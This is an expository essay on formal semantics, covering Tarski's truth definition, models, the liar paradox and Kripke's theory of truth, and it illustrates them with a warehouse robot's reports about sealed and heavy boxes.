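# Tarski, Kripke and Montague: formal theories of meaning for machines that use language

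## What a formal account of a machine's sentences has to deliver

Formal semantics is the study of meaning using mathematical logic. Giving a formal semantics for a language means stating the conditions under which each of its sentences is true and showing how those conditions follow from the words and grammar. Alfred Tarski, Saul Kripke and Richard Montague developed much of the theory between the 1930s and the 1970s. Tarski showed how to define truth for a formal language, Kripke how to evaluate sentences at possible worlds (complete ways things could be), and Montague how to compute the meaning of an English sentence from its words. Machines were not their main subject, but their methods can also be applied to the many sentences machines now produce.

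Suppose a warehouse robot inspects three boxes, a, b and c, and reports, "Every heavy box is sealed." Box a is light and sealed, box b is heavy and sealed, and box c is heavy but not sealed, so the report is false because of box c. Anyone who reads English and can see the boxes will judge this at once, so it is easy to overlook what the judgment depends on: which things count as boxes, which of them "heavy" and "sealed" apply to, how "every" relates those two groups, and the fact that the report concerns this warehouse at this moment. A formal account has to state all of this explicitly, so that the judgment follows without relying on the reader's knowledge of English.

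### The basic concepts

The word "report" blurs a sentence, an utterance and a proposition. The sentence is a string of five English words, which can turn up any number of times. An utterance is one production of that string, by a particular speaker or device at a particular time and place. Suppose the robot displays the sentence on Monday and again on Tuesday, after a worker has taped box c shut. That makes one sentence and two utterances, the first false and the second true. The proposition is what a person accepts in accepting an utterance as true, and a good French translation would express the same one. (Theorists disagree about whether Monday's and Tuesday's utterances express one proposition, true at one time and not the other, or two.)

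In *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, Tarski (1944) applied "true" to sentences, mostly for convenience. He concluded that truth is always relative to a particular language, since the same string can be true in one language and false or meaningless in another. This happens very often with machines. For example, the code "S b" might record a seal in one firm's software and a shortage in another's.

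Philosophers have more often made propositions the bearers of truth. Engel (1998), in *Propositions, sentences and statements*, holds that propositions, however defined, must have two features: they can be true or false, and they have a structure made up of elements. In possible-worlds semantics, a proposition is the set of worlds in which a sentence is true. Such a set can have the first feature, but no part of it corresponds to "heavy" or "sealed". This simplification makes the mathematics much easier but causes trouble with verbs such as "believes".

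The truth conditions of a sentence are the circumstances in which it is true, whether or not they actually hold. The robot's sentence is false today, but a person who understands it also knows that it would be true if someone sealed box c or emptied it until it was no longer heavy.

Lewis (1970), in *General Semantics*, held that an account without truth conditions is not semantics. He was criticizing linguists who explained the meaning of an English sentence by pairing it with "semantic markers", symbols in an artificial notation that he named Markerese. He objected that a person could know the Markerese translation of a sentence without knowing when the sentence is true, so translating it into Markerese explains its meaning no better than translating it into Latin would. Partee (2011), in *Formal Semantics*, gives the linguists' answer with some sympathy. They wanted to describe the mental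 representations behind a speaker's competence, and they took the marker language to be universal and innate. Even if that answer works for people, it can't simply be assumed to work for a machine. An engineer who points to a formula in the robot's memory, or to the numbers inside a neural network, has produced another notation, and Lewis's objection applies to it as well.

Entailment is defined in terms of truth conditions. Sentence A entails sentence B if B is true in every case in which A is true. "Every box is sealed" entails "Every heavy box is sealed", but the converse fails, because a light box could be unsealed while all the heavy ones are sealed. People often act on what a machine's sentences entail as well as on the sentences themselves. For example, a dispatcher who trusts a robot's report that every heavy box is sealed, and who knows that box c is heavy, will conclude that box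 c is sealed and load it on the truck.

The phrase "every case" commits a theory to defining truth under every interpretation. Caponigro (2026), in *Richard Montague's Turn Towards Natural Language*, quotes Montague's remarks on a talk by the philosopher Donald Davidson in Milan in October 1968. Montague agreed with Davidson that the goal was a theory of truth, then corrected himself and said it was a theory of truth under an arbitrary interpretation, because nobody can define logical consequence without one. A theorist can determine whether the robot's sentence is true by checking the actual boxes, but has to consider boxes that do not exist to determine what the sentence entails.

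The extension of an expression is what it stands for in a given situation. A name stands for a thing, a predicate for a set of things, and a sentence for a truth value. In the warehouse, "heavy" has the extension {b, c}, "sealed" has {a, b}, and "Every heavy box is sealed" has the value false. Gottlob Frege gave the standard argument that meaning involves more than extension. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both stand for Venus, but astronomers had to discover this, so a person can understand both phrases without knowing that they stand for the same planet. Frege concluded that an expression has a sense as well as a reference. Similarly, "box c" and "the unsealed box" stand for the same object in the warehouse today, but if a worker tapes box c shut, "the unsealed box" will no longer stand for anything, while "box c" will still stand for that box.

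The philosopher Rudolf Carnap turned Frege's distinction into one that logicians could calculate with. *Semantics*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Carnap, explains that he gave every expression both an extension and an intension. The semantic rules of the language alone fix the intension, while the extension also depends on the facts. Lewis treated an intension as a function that takes a possible situation and returns the expression's extension in that situation. Given today's warehouse, the intension of "the unsealed box" returns box c.

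Lewis argued that intensions do not fully capture meanings. All tautologies have the same intension, since each is true in all circumstances, but he thought it absurd to say that they all have the same meaning.

Carnap's division also separates two kinds of robot error. If the robot's scale is broken, it may leave box c off the list of heavy boxes and report falsely, even though "heavy" still means what it always did. If the robot applies "sealed" to boxes that have an address label, the error is in the meaning of the word. We cannot tell from a single false report which kind of error occurred.

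Compositionality is the principle that the meaning of a whole is fixed by the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Montague Semantics* (2011) illustrates it with "walk and sing". If "walk" stands for the set of walkers and "sing" for the set of singers, a rule for "and" can give the phrase the overlap of the two sets. "John walks and sings" then entails "John walks", because everything in the overlap is also in the set of walkers, so the entailment does not have to be listed separately. If boxes b and c are heavy and boxes a and b are sealed, the same rule gives "heavy and sealed" the set {b, c} ∩ {a, b}, which is {b}. "Every" needs a different rule, under which "Every heavy box is sealed" is true if the set of heavy boxes lies inside the set of sealed things. Since {b, c} does not lie inside {a, b}, the rule correctly makes the sentence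 false.

The usual argument for compositionality is that there are infinitely many sentences and speakers understand ones they have never met, so they must work out the meaning of a sentence from its parts. Partee quotes the version that the philosophers Jerrold Katz and Jerry Fodor gave in 1963. A robot with forty fixed messages doesn't need compositionality, because a table with forty rows can list what they mean. But no table is long enough for a robot that can combine words like "heavy", "sealed", "every" and "not" in new ways.

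### Two kinds of machine

Suppose first that a designer has written the robot's vocabulary by hand. "Heavy" applies to boxes over 20 kilograms, "sealed" applies to boxes held shut by tape, and "a", "b" and "c" name three boxes labelled with those letters. The program prints "Every heavy box is sealed" when it searches its inventory and finds no unsealed box over 20 kilograms. The designer has written down what the symbols mean, but that may not settle the question. If the robot's camera detects shiny tape but cannot tell whether the tape has stuck, the entry in memory tracks whether a box has shiny tape on it, while the specification requires that tape hold the box shut. We would then need an argument to show that the specification determines what "sealed" means.

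Now suppose the robot's sentences come from a language model, a neural network that its developers trained on a huge amount of text, mostly by having it predict the next word. The robot may display exactly the same sentence. The developers chose the text and the training method, but no one wrote down which things "sealed" applies to.

This comparison needs a distinction that Lewis drew between two topics. The first is languages as abstract systems that associate symbols with aspects of the world. The second is the psychological and social facts that make a particular system the one a person or population uses. "Only confusion comes of mixing these two topics," he wrote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) uses "semantic theory" for an account of what expressions mean and "metasemantic theory" for an account of the facts that give them those meanings.

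The designer's specification for the hand-built robot seems to serve both purposes, since it lists the meanings of the robot's symbols and the designer's decision is why the symbols have them. A semantic theory for the language model is easy to find, because its sentences are in English, which already has a semantics thanks to the people who speak it. But there is no agreed metasemantic theory to settle whether anything about the model makes those meanings its own or whether they belong only to its readers.

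Formal semantics was never designed to determine whether a machine understands language. In *Formal semantics*, a survey for a Cambridge handbook, Partee notes that most people in the field treat meanings as abstract objects outside anyone's head, and distinguish semantics from knowledge of semantics. An account of English can therefore be entirely correct without settling whether a given speaker, human or machine, understands a word.

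### From Tarski to Montague

Tarski published his definition of truth in Polish in 1933, and a German translation followed in 1935, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Semantic Theory of Truth*. The definition works upward from the simplest formulas of a language to its complex sentences. With one exception, the languages in that first work had sentences whose meanings were already fixed, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions*. In 1956 Tarski and Robert Vaught published the version that logicians use today, which defines truth in a model. A model consists of a set of objects and an interpretation that assigns an object to every name and a set to every predicate. Partee writes that Tarski aimed to study logical systems and avoid paradox. In 1944 Tarski held that truth can be rigorously defined only for languages with an exactly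 specified structure. For a natural language, he thought one could at best approximate a solution by substituting a regimented language that differs from the original as little as possible.

Carnap adopted Tarski's approach in 1935, and by 1947 he had extended it to cover intensions as well as extensions. He represented a possible world by a state-description, a set of sentences that contains, for each atomic sentence of the language, either that sentence or its negation. "Necessarily A" held if A held in every state-description, so he could express only logical necessity. Kripke's papers of 1959 to 1963 put worlds themselves into the model, along with a relation that determines which worlds are possible relative to a given world. This made it possible to model other kinds of necessity, such as moral obligation. Stig Kanger, Jaakko Hintikka and Montague did similar work at about the same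 time.

Montague had been Tarski's doctoral student at Berkeley, and for most of his career he shared the common view that English was too unruly for this treatment. In a 1964 textbook, he and Donald Kalish called the systematic study of its logic "either extremely laborious or impossible" and added that they would not find it rewarding. Partee observes that ordinary-language philosophers and their formally minded opponents both thought that logical methods did not fit natural language, and so did Chomsky.

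Caponigro traces Montague's change of mind to a seminar he taught in Amsterdam in early 1966 on recent books by W. V. O. Quine and Chomsky, where he seems to have felt that he could do better than either. By August 1967 he had told a symposium that sizeable fragments of English could be treated as precisely as the predicate calculus. He then completed three papers, in 1968, 1969 and 1970. Two were published in 1970 and the third in 1973, two years after he died at forty.

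Montague's "Universal Grammar" opens with the thesis that there is "no important theoretical difference between natural languages and the artificial languages of logicians". Nobody designed English, and its speakers learn it without a rulebook, but Montague thought that one mathematically precise theory could cover the syntax and semantics of both kinds of language. He says so in the rest of the sentence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on him stresses. His method also goes some way towards meeting Tarski's condition, because he wrote down every rule for a fragment of English and so gave that fragment an exactly specified structure. For the rest of English the thesis was unproven, and arguably it still is.

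If the bet is a good one, the same kind of semantic theory can give truth conditions for both the designer's inventory code and the language model's English. The two robots would then differ in what, if anything, makes that theory true of them.

### Five tests

A formal account of what a machine's sentences mean has to pass five tests, and it can do well on some and badly on others.

1. The truth conditions are right. They have to be right for every possible state of the warehouse, including states that never come about. Suppose someone proposes that "Every heavy box is sealed" means that box c is sealed. The proposal gives the correct verdict today, and it would still give the correct verdict if a worker sealed box c. It fails if box c is light and open, because then the robot's sentence is true and box c is not sealed.

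2. The entailments are right. The account has to deliver the inferences that competent speakers accept and no others. Some cases are contentious. Does "Every heavy box is sealed" entail that there is at least one heavy box? Standard logic answers no, many people's first reaction is yes, and whoever gives the account has to choose and defend the choice.

3. The account covers new sentences. A finite stock of words and rules has to yield truth conditions for sentences that nobody listed in advance, such as "No box lighter than box c is both unsealed and next to a heavy one".

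4. The words are tied to the right things. Good entailments do not guarantee this. If an account assigned the labelled boxes to "sealed" and left everything else alone, every purely logical inference would survive, and the robot's report would be about labels. What ties a machine's word to tape and cardboard is the subject of the grounding debate.

5. The machine itself carries the meanings assigned to it. A loudspeaker that plays a recording of "Every heavy box is sealed" produces an English sentence with perfectly good truth conditions, and nothing inside the loudspeaker has anything to do with boxes. In the hand-built robot, an inspector can open the inventory, find the entry for box c, and watch it change when someone tapes the box shut. In a language model nobody put such an entry there, so researchers have to find out whether training produced anything that does the same work.

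## Defining truth for a small language

Tarski's method is easiest to follow on a small language. Suppose the warehouse robot keeps its records in a notation with three names, "a", "b" and "c", and two predicates, "heavy" and "sealed". The notation also has variables (x, y, z and so on), the connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and → (if … then), and the quantifiers ∀ (for every) and ∃ (for some). The variables range only over the three boxes, so the notation needs no predicate for "box". "Every heavy box is sealed" becomes ∀x(heavy(x) → sealed(x)), and "Some heavy box is sealed" becomes ∃x(heavy(x) ∧ sealed(x)). Although the vocabulary is small, the language has infinitely many sentences, because ∧ can join any two sentences into a longer one.

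### The conditions on a definition

Tarski began by separating two languages. The object language, here the robot's notation, is the one whose sentences need truth conditions. A theorist states those conditions in the metalanguage, here English with some set theory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the metalanguage has to contain a copy of the object language, names for all its sentences, and the means to describe its grammar. The two labels are relative, as Tarski (1944) pointed out in *The Semantic Conception of Truth*, because a theorist who wants to define truth for the metalanguage needs a third language to do it in.

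The definition has to meet two conditions. The first, formal correctness, requires the form "For every x, x is true if and only if …", without the word "true" in the part that follows. Tarski also excluded "denotes", "means" and other semantic words, which many mathematicians of the time distrusted. The advantage, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Tarski* (2006) explains, is that a definition using only grammar, set theory and the object language's own vocabulary is consistent as long as the theory in which he states it is consistent.

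The second condition is Convention T, Tarski's test of whether a definition captures truth and not some other property. The definition must make it possible to prove a T-sentence for every sentence of the object language, and to prove that nothing except a sentence of that language is true. One of the robot's T-sentences is:

"sealed(a)" is true if and only if box a is sealed.

The left side of a T-sentence contains a name of the robot's sentence, and the right side translates that sentence into English. T-sentences look trivial when the two languages are nearly the same, but a new employee who reads "S b" on a screen would learn something from "'S b' is true if and only if box b is sealed".

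Tarski called each T-sentence a partial definition of truth because it gives the condition under which one sentence is true. If a language has finitely many sentences, a theorist can combine their T-sentences into a complete definition. *Truth and Proof* (1969) uses the example of a language with exactly 1,000 sentences. A sentence x of that language is true if and only if x is the first sentence on the list and the first sentence holds, or x is the second and the second holds, and so on through the list. This kind of definition is enough for a robot with forty fixed messages.

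A language with infinitely many sentences would need an infinitely long definition of this kind. The single formula "For every A, 'A' is true if and only if A" cannot replace it. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, quotation marks around a letter produce a name of that letter, so the formula does not generalize over sentences.

### Why truth needs satisfaction

We could define truth directly for sentences without quantifiers, working up from short sentences to long ones. For example, "sealed(a) ∧ heavy(b)" is true if and only if both of its parts are true. This method fails for sentences with "every". Removing ∀x from ∀x(heavy(x) → sealed(x)) leaves heavy(x) → sealed(x), which is neither true nor false because x does not stand for any particular box.

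If every box has a name, we can put each name in place of the variable and call the whole sentence true if every resulting sentence is true. But suppose a delivery driver leaves a fourth box that is heavy, open and unnamed, and a worker seals box c. The sentences about a, b and c are then all true, but "Every heavy box is sealed" is false.

Tarski solved the problem by defining satisfaction first. An assignment gives every variable an object, and it satisfies a formula when the formula holds under it. The clauses below define satisfaction for the robot's notation, where g is an assignment and g(x) is the object it gives to x.

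1. g satisfies heavy(x) if and only if g(x) is heavy, and g satisfies heavy(a) if and only if box a is heavy. The clauses for the other variables and names, and for "sealed", follow the same pattern.
2. g satisfies ¬F if and only if g does not satisfy F.
3. g satisfies F ∧ G if and only if g satisfies F and g satisfies G.
4. g satisfies F → G if and only if g does not satisfy F or g satisfies G.
5. g satisfies ∀xF if and only if every assignment that differs from g at most in what it gives to x satisfies F.
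6. g satisfies ∃xF if and only if at least one such assignment satisfies F.

A sentence is a formula with no free variables, meaning that a quantifier governs every variable in it. Since an assignment only affects free variables, either all assignments satisfy a given sentence or none do. Tarski could therefore define a true sentence as one that every assignment satisfies.

Critics told Tarski that his definition was circular, because clause 3 explains ∧ with the word "and", and logicians explain "and" by saying when a sentence containing it is true. Tarski replied that those explanations are not definitions. A system of logic takes some connectives as undefined and defines the others from them without using the word "true", and the truth tables then follow from the definition of truth. His reply answers the objection, but it also shows how much the method takes for granted, since someone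 who did not already understand "and", "every" and "heavy" in the metalanguage could not learn them from the clauses. Clause 1 also matches names with boxes by listing them, and the philosopher Hartry Field later complained that such a list does not explain reference.

To evaluate the robot's two sentences, start with any assignment and change what it gives to x, one box at a time.

| x stands for | heavy(x) | sealed(x) | heavy(x) → sealed(x) | heavy(x) ∧ sealed(x) |
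|---|---|---|---|---|
| box a | no | yes | yes | no |
| box b | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| box c | yes | no | no | no |

Box a satisfies heavy(x) → sealed(x) by clause 4, because it is not heavy. Box b satisfies it because it is sealed. Box c does not, because it is heavy and not sealed. By clause 5, no assignment satisfies ∀x(heavy(x) → sealed(x)), so "Every heavy box is sealed" is false. Clause 6 requires only one box that satisfies heavy(x) ∧ sealed(x). Box b does, so every assignment satisfies ∃x(heavy(x) ∧ sealed(x)), and "Some heavy box is sealed" is true.

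If a worker emptied b and c until neither was heavy, the first sentence would become true and the second false. This follows from the standard practice of translating "every" with → and "some" with ∧. "Every heavy box is sealed" would need a different formula to entail that there are heavy boxes.

The clauses do not yet meet the condition of formal correctness, because they explain satisfaction for long formulas by using the word "satisfies" for shorter ones. Tarski knew how to remove the word. A satisfaction relation is any relation between assignments and formulas that obeys all six clauses for every formula. One can prove, by induction on the length of formulas, that exactly one relation does so. Then g satisfies F if and only if there is a satisfaction relation that holds between g and F. The word "satisfies" no longer occurs on the right side of this definition, because "satisfaction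 relation" abbreviates a long condition about grammar, boxes and sets.

The robot's notation has variables only for boxes, but the metalanguage now has to generalize over relations between assignments and formulas, so it needs more powerful resources than the language it describes. Tarski called such a metalanguage "essentially richer" than the object language, and he found that this richness was both necessary and sufficient for defining truth.

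### The cost of checking

A simple program can implement the clauses. To evaluate ∀x or ∃x, it tries each of the n objects in turn. If one quantifier is inside another, the program goes through all n objects for the inner quantifier each time it tries an object for the outer one. With k nested quantifiers, it may have to make n^k checks.

Suppose the notation gains predicates for "next to" and "lighter than", and the robot has to evaluate "Every box is next to some box that is lighter than every sealed box":

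∀x∃y(next(x, y) ∧ ∀z(sealed(z) → lighter(y, z))).

Evaluating a sentence with three nested quantifiers takes at most 27 checks when there are three boxes. With 1,000 boxes, it can take a billion checks, or about seventeen minutes at a million checks a second. A fourth quantifier could increase that to more than eleven days.

These are upper limits, because the program can stop checking a ∀ when it finds a counterexample and an ∃ when it finds an instance. The part beginning with ∀z depends on y and not on x, so a better program could also evaluate that part once for each y, in a million checks, store the results, and then go through the million pairs of x and y. This takes two million checks instead of a billion, and the sentence has the same truth conditions. An engineer can therefore change the evaluation method without changing the semantics, provided that the method's answers always match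 the semantics.

If a collection of objects is infinite, checking them one by one may never end. The definition still applies, because it states what makes a sentence true, whether or not anyone can find out if it is. In *Truth and Proof*, Tarski's example is the theorem that the three bisectors of every triangle meet in one point. His definition implies that the sentence is true if the bisectors always meet in one point and false if they do not, but only geometry can settle which. For a language about the real numbers, Tarski also found an algorithm that decides which sentences are true by eliminating quantifiers step by step.

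### Truth in a model

So far "heavy" has meant heavy and "sealed" has meant sealed, following Tarski's 1933 definition. But mathematicians often use the same symbol for different things, such as + for addition in many number systems, and want to compare the systems in which a given formula holds. The 1933 definition was awkward for this purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, from 1936 to the late 1940s Tarski avoided calling such formulas true in a structure, and explained in a more roundabout way when a structure counts as a model of a sentence. In 1956 he and Robert Vaught published a definition that made truth in a model official.

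For a model M, write D for its set of objects and I for its interpretation. For the warehouse as it stands, D = {a, b, c}, I gives each name its box, I(heavy) = {b, c} and I(sealed) = {a, b}. Only clause 1 has to change:

g satisfies heavy(x) in M if and only if g(x) belongs to I(heavy).

The other clauses are the same, except that "in M" is added and assignments draw their objects from D. "Every heavy box is sealed" is true in a second model M′, which is like M except that I(sealed) = {a, b, c}.

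M′ can represent the same language in a warehouse where someone has taped box c shut. If all three boxes have address labels, it can also represent today's warehouse and a language in which "sealed" means "has an address label". The mathematics is the same either way, because a model only records which objects a predicate applies to.

Models can also serve as the "cases" in the definition of entailment, which makes that definition precise. If ∀x sealed(x) is true in a model, everything in D belongs to I(sealed). That includes the heavy things, so ∀x(heavy(x) → sealed(x)) is also true in that model. The first sentence therefore entails the second.

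Tarski reached this definition in 1936 after rejecting a simpler one. Under the simpler definition, a conclusion follows from its premises if no replacement of the non-logical words makes the premises true and the conclusion false. He objected that a language may have too few words for this test to work. Suppose the robot's only two-place predicates were "heavier than" and "above". Nothing is heavier than itself or above itself, so no replacement could make "Nothing is heavier than itself" false, and the test would count it as a truth of logic. In a model, "heavier than" can stand for the relation of being at least as heavy, which the language has no word for, and the sentence is then false.

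Whether one sentence entails another depends on which words keep their meanings from one model to the next. If only the connectives and quantifiers do, "Box c is heavy" does not entail "Box c is not light", because some models put box c in both the set of heavy things and the set of light things. A designer who wants the entailment has to exclude those models. Tarski knew that his definition of entailment relied on a division between logical and other words, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes him as skeptical that anyone would find a sharp one.

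### Does truth in a model give meaning?

In "Truth and Meaning" (1967), Donald Davidson proposed that a theory from which all the T-sentences follow could serve as a theory of meaning. Tarski had used translations of the object language to define truth, assuming that the theorist already knows how to translate it. Davidson instead took truth as the notion we already understand and used it to explain meaning. He later applied the idea to the "radical interpretation" of speakers whose language nobody has translated.

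A true T-sentence can give the wrong meaning. Boxes a and b are both sealed, so it is true that "sealed(a)" is true if and only if box b is sealed, even though that sentence is about box a. Davidson answered that the theory must also get the other sentences right. A theory that reaches this result by matching "a" with box b also implies that "heavy(a)" is true if and only if box b is heavy, which is false because box a is light and box b is heavy. This answer works less well for predicates. If the sealed boxes happened to be exactly the boxes with labels, a theory that confused being sealed with having a label would imply nothing false about the warehouse. Davidson later required that T-sentences hold as a matter of law and not by accident. This requirement excludes the case of the labels but goes beyond what Tarski's definition can express.

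Davidson wanted plain truth, without the qualification "in a model". A model-theoretic account of the robot's sentence implies the following:

"sealed(a)" is true in M if and only if the object that M gives to "a" belongs to the set that M gives to "sealed".

This holds for every M, and it would still hold if "a" named the moon and "sealed" meant edible. In "What Model-Theoretic Semantics Cannot Do" (1983), Ernest Lepore objected on these grounds that a hearer could know every such statement without having any idea what a speaker has said. A dispatcher who had learned the six clauses in their model-theoretic form and then saw "sealed(a)" on the screen would know that some object belongs to some set, but not that box a is shut.

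The model theorist replies that one of the models is the intended one, and that plain truth is truth in that model. Once the theorist adds that "a" stands for box a and that "sealed" applies to the boxes that tape holds shut, the ordinary T-sentence follows. The other models are needed to define entailment, for which plain truth is not enough. They are also useful because the same word can refer to different things in different places. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests thinking of the non-logical words as descriptions whose reference depends on the context of use. If a firm installs the same software in a hundred warehouses, "a" refers to a hundred different boxes, so an account that allows for local facts suits the software better than one written for a single building.

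This reply seems to me to skip a step if it treats the intended model as just a set of objects with some lists attached. The dispatcher would learn from the list I(sealed) = {a, b} which boxes the word applies to, but not that those boxes are shut. They would learn that from the description of the set, "the boxes that tape holds shut", which comes from the metalanguage. Lepore is therefore right that the definition of truth in a model does not give meanings by itself. But a theorist can still use all the models for entailment and a well-described one for interpretation.

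### The liar

The robot's notation has no word for truth. English does, and so would any notation in which one machine can comment on the accuracy of another's reports. Suppose the robot's log contains three lines:

L1. Box a is sealed.
L2. L1 is true.
L3. L3 is not true.

The third line leads to a contradiction in three steps.

1. By Convention T, "L3 is not true" is true if and only if L3 is not true.
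2. Anyone who looks at the log can see that L3 is the sentence "L3 is not true".
3. Therefore L3 is true if and only if L3 is not true.

Tarski thought it wrong and dangerous to dismiss this as a joke, since apparently sound reasoning had led to a false conclusion. He traced the problem to two assumptions. The first is that the language is semantically closed, meaning that it has names for its own sentences and a word "true" that applies to them, and that speakers can assert all the T-sentences in it. The second is that the ordinary laws of logic hold. He was unwilling to change logic, so he gave up semantically closed languages.

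Banning sentences that refer to themselves would not be enough to prevent contradictions. Tarski described a book of 100 pages with one sentence on each. Pages 1 to 99 each contain the sentence "The sentence on the next page is true." Page 100 contains "The sentence on page 1 is false." A contradiction still follows, even though no sentence refers to itself.

Another proposal allows "true" only in the phrases "it is true that" and "it is not true that". A speaker can always delete the first and replace the second with "not". Tarski called this the nihilistic approach to truth, a name he took from the Polish philosopher Tadeusz Kotarbiński. It prevents the liar paradox, but it also rules out useful sentences such as "Everything the robot logged on Monday is true". An auditor would have to read out the whole log instead.

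In 1944 Tarski thought that the question of whether everyday English is consistent had no exact meaning, because nobody has specified exactly which strings of English are sentences or which ones speakers may assert. English seems to satisfy both assumptions, which would make it inconsistent. But he would only guess that this was true of a precisely specified language as close as possible to English. In *Truth and Proof* he blamed the universality of everyday language, which people expect to express anything that any language can. He also noted that an exclamation may count as a sentence in one context and not in another, and he excluded "this" and "here" from formalized languages because speakers may assert a sentence containing them in one place and deny it in another.

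Tarski did not regard formalized and natural languages as opposites. The formalized languages that interested him were fragments of natural languages with a complete vocabulary and precise grammar, or languages that people could translate into natural ones. A designer's inventory code can meet that standard, unlike the unrestricted English that a language model produces.

### Truth that a language cannot define

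A version of the liar also arises in languages with no word for "true", provided that they can express the arithmetic of the natural numbers. Give every sentence of such a language its own number, and write ⌜B⌝ for the number of sentence B. Claims about sentences can then take the form of claims about numbers. Kurt Gödel's methods yield a result called the fixed-point lemma: for any formula A(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence B such that arithmetic proves

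B ↔ A(⌜B⌝),

where ↔ means "if and only if". Now suppose that some formula Tr(x) of the language defined truth for that same language. Apply the lemma to ¬Tr(x). This gives a sentence B with

B ↔ ¬Tr(⌜B⌝).

Convention T requires Tr(⌜B⌝) ↔ B. Together with B ↔ ¬Tr(⌜B⌝), this implies Tr(⌜B⌝) ↔ ¬Tr(⌜B⌝), a contradiction. So if arithmetic is consistent, no formula of its language defines truth for that language. This is Tarski's undefinability theorem. Unlike the argument about the log, its proof does not depend on where a sentence is written.

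Provability, unlike truth, can be defined in arithmetic. Whether one sentence follows from others by the rules of proof depends only on the shapes of the sentences, and arithmetic can describe those shapes using the numbers assigned to the sentences. Provability and truth therefore cannot coincide. Since everything provable from true axioms by reliable rules is true, some arithmetical truths must be unprovable from those axioms. A theorem-proving program with a fixed set of true axioms and reliable rules will fail to prove some arithmetical truths, however long it runs.

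In *How Tarski defined the undefinable*, Cieśliński explains how Tarski could both define truth and prove it undefinable. Truth for an object language is undefinable in that language but definable in a richer metalanguage. Truth for the metalanguage is definable in a still richer one, which leads to Tarski's hierarchy of languages.

In the hierarchy, each occurrence of "true" belongs to a level. L1 does not contain the word, so it is at level 0. L2 becomes "L1 is true₁", where "true₁" applies only to true sentences of level 0, and this makes L2 a true sentence of level 1. L3 becomes "L3 is not true₁". Because L3 contains "true₁", it is not a sentence of level 0, so it is not true₁. In concluding this, we assert L3 itself. Cieśliński warns against inferring that L3 is therefore true₁, because "true₁" does not apply to sentences of L3's level. L3 is true₂, so there is no contradiction.

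### One word for truth

The hierarchy is consistent, but it does not match how people use the word "true". Kripke (1975), in *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, objected that English has only one such word and that speakers often could not choose a level for it even if they tried. Someone who says that all of Nixon's utterances about Watergate are false would have to pick a level above everything Nixon said about it, without knowing what he said.

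In Kripke's harder case, Nixon's aide John Dean says that everything Nixon says about Watergate is false, and Nixon says the same about Dean. Each means to include the other's remark, so each remark would need a higher level than the other. Yet ordinary facts can settle whether each remark is true. If Dean has said another true thing about Watergate, Nixon's remark is false, and if everything else Nixon has said about Watergate is also false, Dean's remark is true.

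Kripke also showed that a paradox can depend on circumstances. Suppose another log has three lines: "Box a is sealed", "Box c is sealed" and "Most of the lines in this log are not true". The first line is true and the second is false. If the third is true, only one of the three lines is not true, so the third is false. If the third is false, two of the three are not true, so it is true. If a worker then tapes box c shut, the first two lines are true and the third is simply false, so the paradox disappears. The third line's wording is the same in both cases, so no check on grammar or vocabulary could have identified the problem. Kripke concluded that a theory of truth has to allow for sentences that are paradoxical only in some circumstances.

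Kripke's alternative keeps a single predicate "true" and lets it be undefined for some sentences. At each stage, one set contains the sentences to which "true" applies, another contains those to which it does not, and a sentence may be in neither. For compound sentences, Kripke used the logician Stephen Kleene's rules. The negation of an undefined sentence is undefined. "F or G" is true if either part is true, even if the other is undefined, and false only if both are false.

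Both sets start empty. At each later stage, the first set contains exactly the sentences that were true at the previous stage, and the second contains those that were false. For the original log, this gives the following:

| Stage | "True" applies to | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | true | undefined | undefined |
| 1 | L1 | true | true | undefined |
| 2 | L1, L2 | true | true | undefined |
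| 3 | L1, L2 | true | true | undefined |

L1 gets its value from the box. L2 gets a value only after "true" applies to L1. L3 never gets a value, because "true" would first have to be settled for L3 itself. At stage 2 the predicate applies to exactly the sentences that are true at stage 2, so further stages change nothing. Kripke called this a fixed point. In a language with infinitely many sentences, the process may have to continue past all the finite stages. But a sentence never loses or changes its value once it has one, so the process must stop when no more sentences can be settled.

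Kripke called sentences that receive a value in this way "grounded." L1 and L2 are grounded, but L3, the liar, is not. L4, a line that reads "L4 is true," is also ungrounded, but one can stipulate that it is true or that it is false and build a fixed point on either choice. L3 is paradoxical because no fixed point gives it a value.

L3 is not true₁ but is true₂ under Tarski's hierarchy, whereas it has no truth value under Kripke's construction, which uses one word "true" for the whole log. Kripke's version seems the better fit for machines that report on one another's reports, since no designer could assign levels to logs that do not exist yet.

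Kripke's theory also has a limitation. We can see from the table that L3 never becomes true, but the robot cannot correctly record this by adding the line "L3 is not true", because that line is undefined as well. We have to state it in the metalanguage, and Kripke acknowledged that this might be a weakness of his theory.

*Pointers to Truth* (Gaifman 1992) opens with a conversation in which Jack says that what he is saying at that moment is nonsense, and Jill agrees that what he said is nonsense. Jack seems to have spoken nonsense, and Jill seems to be right. Similarly, if a second robot reads the log and displays "L3 is not true", its report looks correct, although it consists of the same words as L3. Gaifman solves this by evaluating particular utterances and inscriptions instead of sentences, so the line in the log can lack a truth value while the second robot's report is true.

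## Adding possible worlds

The robot's notation can describe the boxes, but a working robot also needs to handle sentences such as "Box c might be sealed", "Every heavy box must be sealed" and "The robot knows that box c is heavy". Tarski's definition has no clause for "might", "must" or "knows", and we cannot model one on his clause for ¬, which works because the truth value of ¬A depends only on the truth value of A. Suppose box c is heavy and unsealed, and the robot has weighed it but cannot see whether it has a seal. Then "Box c is heavy" and "Box c is not sealed" are both true, but the robot knows only the first. So the truth value of A does not determine whether the robot knows that A.

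As far as the robot can tell, box c may be sealed. A single model records only one arrangement of heavy and sealed boxes. The same language has many other models, but the original model doesn't specify which of them are possible given what the robot can tell. Possible-worlds semantics adds these alternatives and a relation between them.

### Frames and truth at a world

A frame consists of a non-empty set W of worlds and an accessibility relation R between them. We write wRv when v is accessible from w, meaning that v counts as possible from w. A valuation gives every atomic sentence, such as sealed(c), a truth value at every world. A frame with a valuation is a Kripke model, and each world in it plays the role that a whole model played for Tarski.

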